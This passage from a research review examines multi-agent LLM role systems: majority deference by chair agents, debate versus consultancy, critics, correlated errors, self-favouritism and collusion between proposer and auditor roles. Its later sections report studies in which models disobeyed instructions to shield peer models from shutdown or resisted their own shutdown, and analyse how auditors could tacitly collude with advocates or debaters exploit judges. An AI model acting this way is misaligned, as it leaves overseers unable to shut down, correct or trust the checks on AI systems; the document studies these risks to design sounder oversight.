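|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% | 25% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 36% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% | 33% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
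| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% | 27% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% | 29% | 30% |
| All models | 48% | 31% | 28% | 34% |

With the plain prompt, the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 points. They had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5, whose 20% matches its own reading of the papers, but they had a very strong effect on GLM-5.3.

The adversarial version changes the reviewers' scores, position and quality of argument together, so Xie and colleagues also varied these separately. Removing every numerical score reduced how often chairs followed the majority by only 3 points. When two specific reviews faced two generic ones, the chairs favoured the specific side by 17 to 20 points more than their reading of the paper alone would predict, so they could evidently recognise a better-argued review. But in a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the share of chairs that followed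 the generic majority rose from 28% to 53% to 62% as that majority grew from 2:1 to 3:1 to 4:1.

Whether this is a failure depends on how much evidence the majority's agreement provides. When three reviewers have each read the paper, their agreement is some evidence, even if they explain themselves badly. Xie and colleagues had two machine-learning researchers check the reviews of four papers. Both found the lone dissenter's individual points accurate more often than those of a reviewer in the majority. Yet one judged the majority's side better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other on three. The experiment therefore shows that the number of reviewers on a side influences the chairs, but not that the chairs were wrong to be influenced. The case against deferring to a majority is stronger in a role system, where the three agents who agree may be one model called three times.

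Listing the duties removed the majority's average influence, but it may have done so partly by making chairs suspicious of majorities. GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the majority, whose reviews were generic, in 25% of cases. Its reading of the paper alone would predict 43%, so it apparently favoured the dissenter. In the control version, where the majority had the specific reviews, agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91% across all models. The effect can also depend on the program that runs the agent. On the 20 hardest cases in each setting, the list raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's overall score by 0.26 in one program and by 0.02 in another.

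The program chair added almost no check on the area chair. With the plain prompt, its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 adversarial cases. When instructed to override any recommendation that merely tallied votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B alone produced 28 of the 48 disagreements. The program chair had the same files and could have decided differently. It may have deferred to the recommendation or read the files the same way, and the figures do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the area chair's response to the majority passed almost unchanged into the final decision. A designer could try making the second agent decide before it sees the recommendation, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

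### One adviser or two opposed advocates

In a setup researchers call consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions, so the judge sees only the evidence and arguments that model chooses. A debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose what the first model leaves out.

Two studies from 2024 shaped later work. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text the judge could not see, and found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results further. Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently work better than having the judge answer alone.

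Both studies still found judges more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this holds when the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time. An adviser free to choose its answer would be right more often, so this requirement makes debate look better by comparison. A lone adviser can still mislead judges, as in an earlier experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), where judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

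Opposed advocates seem to help human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for people but a mixed one for models. They recruited 507 people for five experiments and tested eight models as judges. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, one debater argued that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other that it focused on exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single adviser. The judges chose between the two statements before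 and after the debate or advice.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Among people who had a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison favours debate, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start.

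The gap between people and models is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. Most of the models could already answer correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues also tested judges whose prompts contained either a true or a false general belief about the topic, so about half started out wrong, as the people had. With these prompts, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve.

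In Claude Sonnet 4's results, debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% among judges with a fixed true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% among those with a fixed false belief. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% among those with the false belief, so a single adviser could move judges away from either belief. Debate made judges harder to mislead than consultancy did, but also harder to correct, perhaps because they could find something in the transcript to support what they already believed. This pattern comes from one model, and with most of the others, debate did correct some judges with false beliefs.

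Adding judges did not solve the problem if they talked to each other. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels that had to agree were right 44.0% of the time, compared with 53.8% for panels that voted without discussion. These results support having jurors vote independently in systems with a jury, such as D3.

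All of these debaters followed prompts and were not rewarded for winning. Debaters that are rewarded for winning may be more dangerous. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues in which training through debate reduced such exploitation, compared with a standard method in which a model provides the reward. Outsiders can also attack role-structured debates through the agents' prompts.

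### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a problem and argued for its answer, while a critic decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, but the adviser was free to argue for its own answer, which avoids an unfair comparison between debate and an adviser forced to lie. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that code can check.

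Elasky and colleagues measured the judge with macro-F1, which prevents it from scoring well by approving everything. For the correct answers, let *P* be the share of the judge's approvals that are right and *R* the share of correct answers that it approves. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The same formula gives a second value for the incorrect answers and the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

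| Task | Critic and proposer | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that improved, the judge approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones.

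Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the criticism. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic joined, taking the critic's word instead. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule.

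Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave most of the benefit and used fewer resources than a full debate. This supports the Tribunal's rule against letting its Advocate and Challenger answer each other, at least for tasks where the judge can test a specific objection.

### When a critic makes judging worse

A critic told to disagree has a different effect. In experiments in *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge compared two answers to a question, then a critic, which was encouraged to reach a different decision, challenged the judge's. The judge could revise its decision after each exchange.

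To measure bias, Ma and colleagues ran each case twice, with one irrelevant change. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them, added a statement that most people preferred one, or had the judge work out the problem before comparing the answers. Lengthening an answer tests one element of persuasive style, and the statement about other people is a plain show of numbers. If *N* is the number of cases, the consistency rate is

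CR = (number of cases with the same decision in both runs) / *N*.

The table gives the results on MT-Bench when DeepSeek-V3 played both judge and critic.

| Change | No critic | After one exchange | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Length of one answer | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| "Most people prefer this one" | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Working out the problem first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% |

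Consistency fell in the first exchange for every pairing of judge and critic, and later exchanges mostly failed to restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their results do not prove this. A judge under pressure to reconsider may change its mind more or less at random, which would lower consistency under all four changes even if the judge favoured longer or popular answers no more than before.

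A judge that read several other models' separate decisions, without any exchange, was almost as consistent as one working alone, usually within 2 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were reordered was 83.1% after three exchanges with a critic modified so that answer order could not affect it, compared with 79.3% alone and 64.8% with an ordinary copy of itself as critic. All of these models are old, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer ones.

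A fixed negative stance can also pull a judgement in one direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. They compared a single judge with a pair of judges, one instructed to be strict and the other lenient. The pair read each other's scores and reasons over several rounds, and their final score was the average of the two.

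| Method | Essays: mean score | Essays: typical error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorers | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.94 | 0.68 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
| Strict and lenient pair | 2.90 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 0.69 |

The typical error is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the human score. Song and colleagues found that a strict judge and a lenient judge who discussed their scores ended well below the midpoint of the scores they gave alone, so the two roles did not balance each other. Two neutral judges who held the same kind of discussion did about as well as a single judge on the summaries and somewhat worse on the essays. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the opposed roles.

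Hiding the numerical scores from the pair made the errors larger, which counts against the idea that the lenient judge moved towards the strict judge's scores only because it could see them. Giving the two roles to different models did not fix the problem, and no mixed pair beat the better of its two models working alone. The results resemble Dietrich's finding that charitable advocates drift towards criticism, and suggest that designers should not rely on a lenient role to cancel out a strict one.

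These results may differ from the programming and puzzle results because the judges initially erred in different directions. Song's single judge already scored below the human scorers, so a strict partner pushed its scores further from theirs. Most of Elasky's judges approved too readily, so an objection helped. The exception, Opus 4.5, rejected too readily and gained mainly by accepting more correct answers, which a critic can bring about only if it is free to agree. A judge can also test an objection to code or a puzzle solution, but there is no comparable test for an essay's score.

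In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a critic by removing it from a panel of agents. They trained a model to propose research ideas and rewarded it when the panel decided that an idea matched the main method of a published paper. The first version of the panel had a Moderator to keep the discussion on topic, an Analyst to compare the idea with the paper, a Critic to attack the Analyst's reasoning, and an Evaluator to decide. They tested versions of the panel on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. In the table, precision is the share of panel-approved ideas that the experts also approved, and recall is the share of expert-approved ideas that the panel also approved.

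| Panel | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge, one call | 85% | 49% |
| First panel without the Critic | 89.7% | 32.2% |
| First panel without the Moderator | 97.7% | 20.5% |
| First panel without the Evaluator | 100% | 3.3% |
| First panel with an extra Critic and Analyst | 92.4% | 20.0% |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator | 100% | 30.0% |

Salimi and colleagues describe the effect of removing the Critic as minor. Removing the Analyst did more harm, lowering precision to 78.0%. They concluded that too many critics push a panel towards rejecting good ideas. Their final design has no Critic, and its two Analysts challenge each other instead.

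The final panel rejects 70% of the ideas that the experts approved, and its overall accuracy is 78%, compared with 82% for the single judge. Salimi and colleagues accept this because a false approval would teach the model being trained to repeat a bad idea, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. A system that has to issue warnings could not accept the same trade-off. The panel's perfect precision may not hold on new ideas, because the researchers used the same 177 examples to choose among more than fifty prompts and thirteen panels.

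## Shared errors and favouritism between roles

An advocate and an auditor that run on the same model share the errors it learned in training, even if their prompts give them different tasks. A prompt can make the auditor more suspicious, but the person writing it rarely knows which passages the model tends to misread, so they usually can't warn the auditor about them.

Suppose three checks each miss 5% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, about 1 in 8,000 faults gets past all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125). If they all miss the same faults, 1 in 20 gets through.

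Even a small overlap in what the checks miss can let many more faults through. Suppose three checks each miss 5% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, about 1 fault in 8,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same 1% of faults and their other misses are unrelated, about 1 in 100 gets through, which is 80 times as many.

### Error consistency in the Tribunal

Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate procedures agree often just by being right. Pavlíček and colleagues correct for this with a measure called error consistency. Let *p*T and *p*J be the shares of claims that the Tribunal and a single judge get right, and *c*obs the share on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, that share would be

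*c*exp = *p*T · *p*J + (1 − *p*T)(1 − *p*J),

and the error consistency is

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp).

It is 0 when the errors coincide as often as the two accuracies predict, and 1 when they fall on exactly the same claims.

The team's earlier trial on 100 claims, with one 9B model in every role, provides an example. The Tribunal issued 50 certificates, of which 28 were correct. The judge was right on 25 of the same 50 claims. All 22 wrong certificates fell on claims that the judge also got wrong, so both were right on 25 claims and both were wrong on 22:

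*c*obs = (25 + 22) / 50 = 0.94

*c*exp = 0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.50

κ = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88

Pavlíček and colleagues report the counts but not this value of κ. They also report that 43 of the 50 certificates carried the judge's own verdict. Since 25 of those were correct, 18 of the 22 wrong certificates repeated the judge's wrong verdict.

No certificate in that trial overturned a correct verdict, but this does not necessarily mean the audit was careful, because a procedure that makes the same mistakes as the judge will rarely contradict it. The shared model may not be the only cause of these shared mistakes, since both procedures also started from the same retrieved web pages, and a bad page can mislead two quite different models. In the main study, which used evidence collected by human annotators, the error consistency between the 9B Tribunal and the 9B judge was 0.65.

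### An auditor from another model family

The usual remedy for shared errors is to run the roles on models from different developers. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this by keeping the 27B Qwen model as proposer and replacing the Qwen auditor with Gemma, a Google model of similar size. The table compares each Tribunal's errors with those of two single judges.

| Proposers | Auditor | κ with a judge on the proposers' model | κ with a judge on the auditor's model |
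|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Each value is uncertain by about ±0.15, so the rise from 0.43 to 0.54 with the Gemma auditor may be due to chance. Still, the table shows no sign that Gemma made the certificates more independent. On claims that the 27B judge got wrong, 32 of 59 certificates were also wrong with the Gemma auditor, and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor.

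As single judges, the 27B Qwen model and Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, while the two Qwen models of different sizes had only 0.52. Much of the overlap in the larger models' errors was probably due to caution. In the study, 113 of the 27B judge's 141 wrong verdicts were "not enough information", and Gemma also declined to decide far more often than the 9B model.

The most independent combination paired the cautious 27B proposers with the more decisive 9B auditor. Its certificates also improved the proposers' judge the most, by 10 points. The all-9B Tribunal had the highest κ, but its certificates improved its proposers' judge by only 3 points. This pattern is worth testing again, but six assignments of models and two judges are too few to establish it as a rule.

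### Three roles on one model

*More Debate, Same Evidence*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, measures errors shared between roles. Three agents, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat, decide whether the supplied evidence supports a claim. The skeptic looks for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checks that the evidence covers every name, quantity and part of the claim. Each agent votes alone, reads the others' arguments and votes again. The skeptic's veto affects the outcome only when no verdict has two votes, for instance when one agent abstains and the others disagree.

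The baseline was a single call to GPT-5 mini.

| Dataset | Single call | Panel | Difference in points | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | Yes |
| Composed (four claims joined together) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | Yes |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | No |
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | No |
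| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | No |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | Yes |

The panel and the baseline used different models, so the table cannot show what the roles contributed. A single call to a reasoning model scored 90.9% on VitaminC, well above the panel. The paper also lists the panel as 2.3 points behind that model on WiCE and RAGTruth, but its accuracies elsewhere imply that the panel was ahead on both.

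The correlations between the roles' errors don't depend on the baseline. A correlation of 0 means that two agents' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they err on the same cases. The correlation between the advocate and the domain expert ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across the six datasets. The skeptic was more independent of the advocate on WiCE (0.29) and SciFact (0.38), the two datasets on which the panel did worse than the baseline. On those datasets, the advocate and domain expert erred together so often (0.93 and 0.89) that they could outvote the skeptic before its veto applied. The correlations don't show whether the skeptic was right in those disputes, since an independent agent can still be wrong.

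Rewriting the roles' prompts hardly helped. On 120 new cases, the panel got 49 wrong with the original prompts and with each of the seven alternatives. The best alternative raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. The whole gain came from seven cases on which the panel had previously abstained, and it was not significant after correction for the number of alternatives tried.

### Errors shared across companies

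Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that the overlap is greater between accurate models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

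*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main dataset, *r* was 0.391, so *n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could take *n* above 2.6. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those. The best single model matched the panel on this dataset and beat it on two others.

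Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but they often disagreed, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The panel also included fairly old models such as GPT-4o. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an even stronger correlation, 0.56, between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

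Some of this overlap comes from the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by measuring how much more two models agree than the appeal of a wrong answer would predict. A false finding gets through a role system whether the shared error comes from the question or the models, but the remedy depends on which it is. If the passage is misleading, checking another source may help more than adding another model.

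All of these studies compare models that answer the same question separately. An auditor instead sees a quotation that a proposer has already selected as evidence, so the overlap between its errors and the proposer's may be higher or lower than in these studies. The Tribunal study is one of the few that test this overlap directly.

### When mixing models helps

Other research supports mixing models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work and names model mixing as the factor researchers most consistently credit when debate works. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) proposes choosing a model at random from a pool for each reply, so models trained on different data can compensate for one another's weaknesses. However, when *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared debates between three small models, mixed teams only occasionally beat the best team made of copies of one model.

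The disagreement is partly due to what the panel is compared with. A mixed panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one. In the Colombian law study, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given.

Hossain and colleagues made judges' errors more independent by mixing strong and weak models than by mixing models from different companies. The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of their majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3% by themselves. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed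 panel did best, with 71.3%.

A weak model may seem independent of a strong one largely because it makes many mistakes that the strong one does not. Such an auditor would catch some of an advocate's errors but also reject many sound findings. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers. For a role system, the equivalent test would count how many of the advocate's false findings each candidate auditor accepts and how many of its true ones it rejects.

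### Judges that prefer text like their own

Favouritism is a separate problem from shared error. An auditor may understand the evidence and still judge a finding too generously because of who wrote it, or because it reads like the auditor's own work.

A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so researchers have to control for quality to detect favouritism. *Play Favorites* (2025) did this and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small effects in both directions. Gemma and Llama were 3.8% and 2.6% more favourable to their own family's texts than other judges were, while Qwen was 2.8% less favourable to its own.

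Hiding who wrote each answer may do little to stop judges from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding authorship removed only about 8% of this bias. Because the judges then did not know who had written each answer, the paper describes the remaining bias as an affinity for their own kind of output.

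*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Its judges assessed selections rather than generated prose, and their preference for their own work disappeared without labels. They scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it. The two results are compatible if style reveals the author of a paragraph but not of a selection. Hiding names would then help more when agents pass on choices or quotations than when they pass on essays. The Tribunal's Auditor reads quotations from the sources, so it has little of the proposers' own writing to favour.

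### Hiding names in TRUST

Dietrich measured the effect of names in TRUST, where advocates may revise their scores after reading each other's comments. Suppose an advocate first gives a score of *a*, the other two average *m*, and the advocate then changes its score by Δ. The signal is

*s* = Δ · sign(*m* − *a*),

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. In the minimum-wage example, the balanced advocate went from 0 to −1 while *m* was −0.5, so *s* = (−1) × (−1) = +1, a move towards its peers. The average of all such signals, leaving out cases where *m* equals *a*, is the identity bias coefficient.

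The advocates can see names in the fact-check, which identifies the model that produced it, and in the other advocates' comments. Dietrich hid the names first in the comments alone and then in both places.

| Models playing the advocates | Coefficient, names shown | Coefficient, all names hidden | Effect of showing all names | Effect of showing names in comments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all roles | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 | −0.009 |
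| Gemini 2.5 Flash in all roles | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 | −0.018 |
| GPT-5.2 in all roles | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 | +0.003 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 | +0.003 |

Dietrich's data are too noisy to support the conclusions that visible names make advocates on the same model conform more, that they make advocates in a mixed team conform less, and that hiding names in only one place conceals the bias. Dietrich reports that none of the differences reaches the usual standard of significance. Both experiments also included the same condition, with every name visible, and its results differed between them by more than the effects attributed to names. Gemini's coefficient changed from 0.407 to 0.469 and the mixed team's from 0.354 to 0.391.

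The advocates moved towards one another even when all names were hidden, so seeing the other scores and arguments mattered far more than knowing who wrote them. Deference and justified corrections both count as positive in the coefficient, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

In the earlier design paper, Dietrich argued that writing style would be a weak clue to which model wrote a text, since the texts are only 100 to 300 words long and the role prompt shapes the writing. Dietrich had not tested this, but suggested a simple test, asking a model who wrote each text and checking whether its guesses beat chance. Even if they did not, this would not rule out favouritism, because the judges of medical answers favoured their own texts without being told which were theirs.

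### Models that protect other models

Dietrich's concern about names came from a more extreme form of favouritism. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would disobey its instructions in order to protect another model, its peer, from shutdown. The experimenters only told each model about its past dealings with the peer and never asked it to protect the peer. All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in some of the tests. They protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. The highest rate of protection was 99%.

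*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the main tests on five of these models. It confirmed that they protect peers, and cooperative peers more than others, but it did not consistently reproduce the original rates. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while the rate for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash.

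The replication then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how much they protected the person and the AI system. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AI systems in particular. They may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, although the experiment did not test why they acted as they did.

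A peer can also change how a model behaves when it faces shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a smaller experiment with four models, in which GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1% of cases without a peer and 43% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2% and 83%. The responses varied, however, and some were full compliance.

These results apply only indirectly to advocates and auditors. An auditor that rejects a finding about bus lanes does not shut down the advocate, and TRUST's advocates showed no clear response to names when only a score was at stake. The risk would be greater in a system that replaced any advocate whose findings failed too often and told the auditor so. The auditor could then protect an advocate without colluding with it. A designer can avoid this by keeping the consequences out of the auditor's prompt and giving the auditor no history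 of working with particular agents.

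## Collusion between roles

Collusion requires at least two agents, each acting as it does partly because of how the other acts. An auditor that protects an advocate of its own accord is not colluding, because the advocate does nothing in return and may not know about it.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit if the agents exchange messages that propose or confirm a joint course of action. It is tacit if they exchange no such messages but each follows the same course because the others do. Economists draw the same distinction for firms, which can fix prices at a secret meeting or keep them high without one because each has learned that every price cut provokes another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without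 implying intent or understanding. With that usage, researchers can test for collusion without establishing whether a model intends to collude.

Suppose the advocate in the bus-lane case presents the council report as if it covered the whole city. The critic notices but stays silent because the advocate has promised not to attack the critic's findings in the next case. This is explicit collusion. The collusion would be tacit if the advocate had promised nothing, but the critic had seen over several cases that the advocate attacks its findings only after being criticised.

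Mutual approval is harder to classify because tacit collusion and two independent lapses can leave the same record. Two agents that check each other's work may, after many cases, both approve everything without looking at the evidence, though neither has sent a message about it. They are colluding tacitly if each would go back to checking once the other started to reject its work, because each agent's approval then depends on the other's. The lapses are independent if each agent has separately learned that approving takes less effort.

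Two copies of one model that both misread "one avenue" as "the whole city" share an error but are not colluding, since each would make the mistake with any partner. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of agents that evaluate other models, uses the word more loosely when it warns that copies of a cooperative model might "implicitly collude" by agreeing politely instead of debating. If the model is as polite to every partner, its politeness is also a shared tendency, and the remedies for shared error apply.

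These cases suggest testing for collusion by changing how one agent behaves, such as whether it returns favours, and seeing whether the other responds. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists collusion among the effects that exist only as a relation between agents. A fair comparison therefore has to keep both agents rather than run one alone.

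### When a return favour pays

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models researchers who meet as strangers and agree to review each other's conference papers favourably. The model predicts that the arrangement cannot form. Once a reviewer has the partner's paper, inflating the review takes effort and gains the reviewer nothing, because the partner decides separately how to review the reviewer's own paper. The paper also derives a condition under which the exchange becomes sustainable, and a detection rate above which no partnership survives.

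The textbook model of repeated exchange shows why the future matters. Suppose a favour is worth *b* to the agent that receives it and costs *c* to the agent that does it, and that after each exchange another follows with probability δ. Two agents that keep exchanging favours can each expect a total of (*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ). An agent that takes a favour and returns none gets *b* once, after which its partner stops. Keeping the bargain pays if

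(*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c* / *b*.

If doing a favour loses an agent 1 point and gains the other agent 4, the bargain holds only if the chance of another exchange, δ, is at least 25%. If the agents meet only once, δ is 0 and the bargain fails.

Two features of role systems make such bargains harder to sustain. An agent that starts each case without memory cannot know whether its partner kept its side of an earlier bargain, so a threat to stop cooperating has no force. Also, an auditor can approve an advocate's finding, but the advocate usually has nothing to offer in return. A designer could accidentally give advocates something to offer, for instance by letting them rate the auditor or by having the agents swap roles between cases.

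Language models may not act as their payoffs would suggest. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a system in which review scores determine access, which makes reviewers competitors. Its language-model reviewers sabotaged one another within their groups, which a payoff-based model did not predict.

### Counting the agents that must act together

Chen and colleagues measure the smallest number of participants who must act together to bring about an outcome *x*. This measure, written *m*(*x*), also applies when the outcome is forbidden. A group is minimal if it can bring about *x* but fails when any member leaves.

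In a system with three roles, a proposer submits findings, an auditor approves them and an applier publishes them. Let *x* be the publication of the false finding that the council report covers the whole city. If the applier's tool can publish any text, the applier is sufficient by itself and *m*(*x*) = 1, however carefully the other two work. If code restricts the tool to findings that the proposer has submitted and the auditor has approved, the only minimal group is {proposer, auditor, applier}, so *m*(*x*) = 3.

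Adding a second auditor raises *m*(*x*) from 3 to 4 only if both auditors must approve a finding. If either can approve it, *m*(*x*) stays at 3, and there are two minimal groups of three because the proposer can collude with either auditor.

However, more agents may have to take part than have to collude. An applier that publishes whatever the auditor approved is only doing its job. An honest auditor that reads the council report will reject the false finding, so the proposer and the auditor must collude to get it published. But if the auditor relies on the proposer's description of the report instead of reading it, even an honest auditor will approve the finding, and the proposer needs no accomplice.

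| Arrangement | Must take part | Must break their duty |
|---|---|---|
| Applier can publish anything | 1 | 1 (applier) |
| Applier needs the auditor's approval, and the auditor reads the report | 3 | 2 (proposer and auditor) |
| Same, but either of two auditors can approve | 3 | 2 (proposer and one auditor) |
| Same, but both auditors must approve | 4 | 3 (proposer and both auditors) |
| One auditor, which relies on the proposer's description | 3 | 1 (proposer) |

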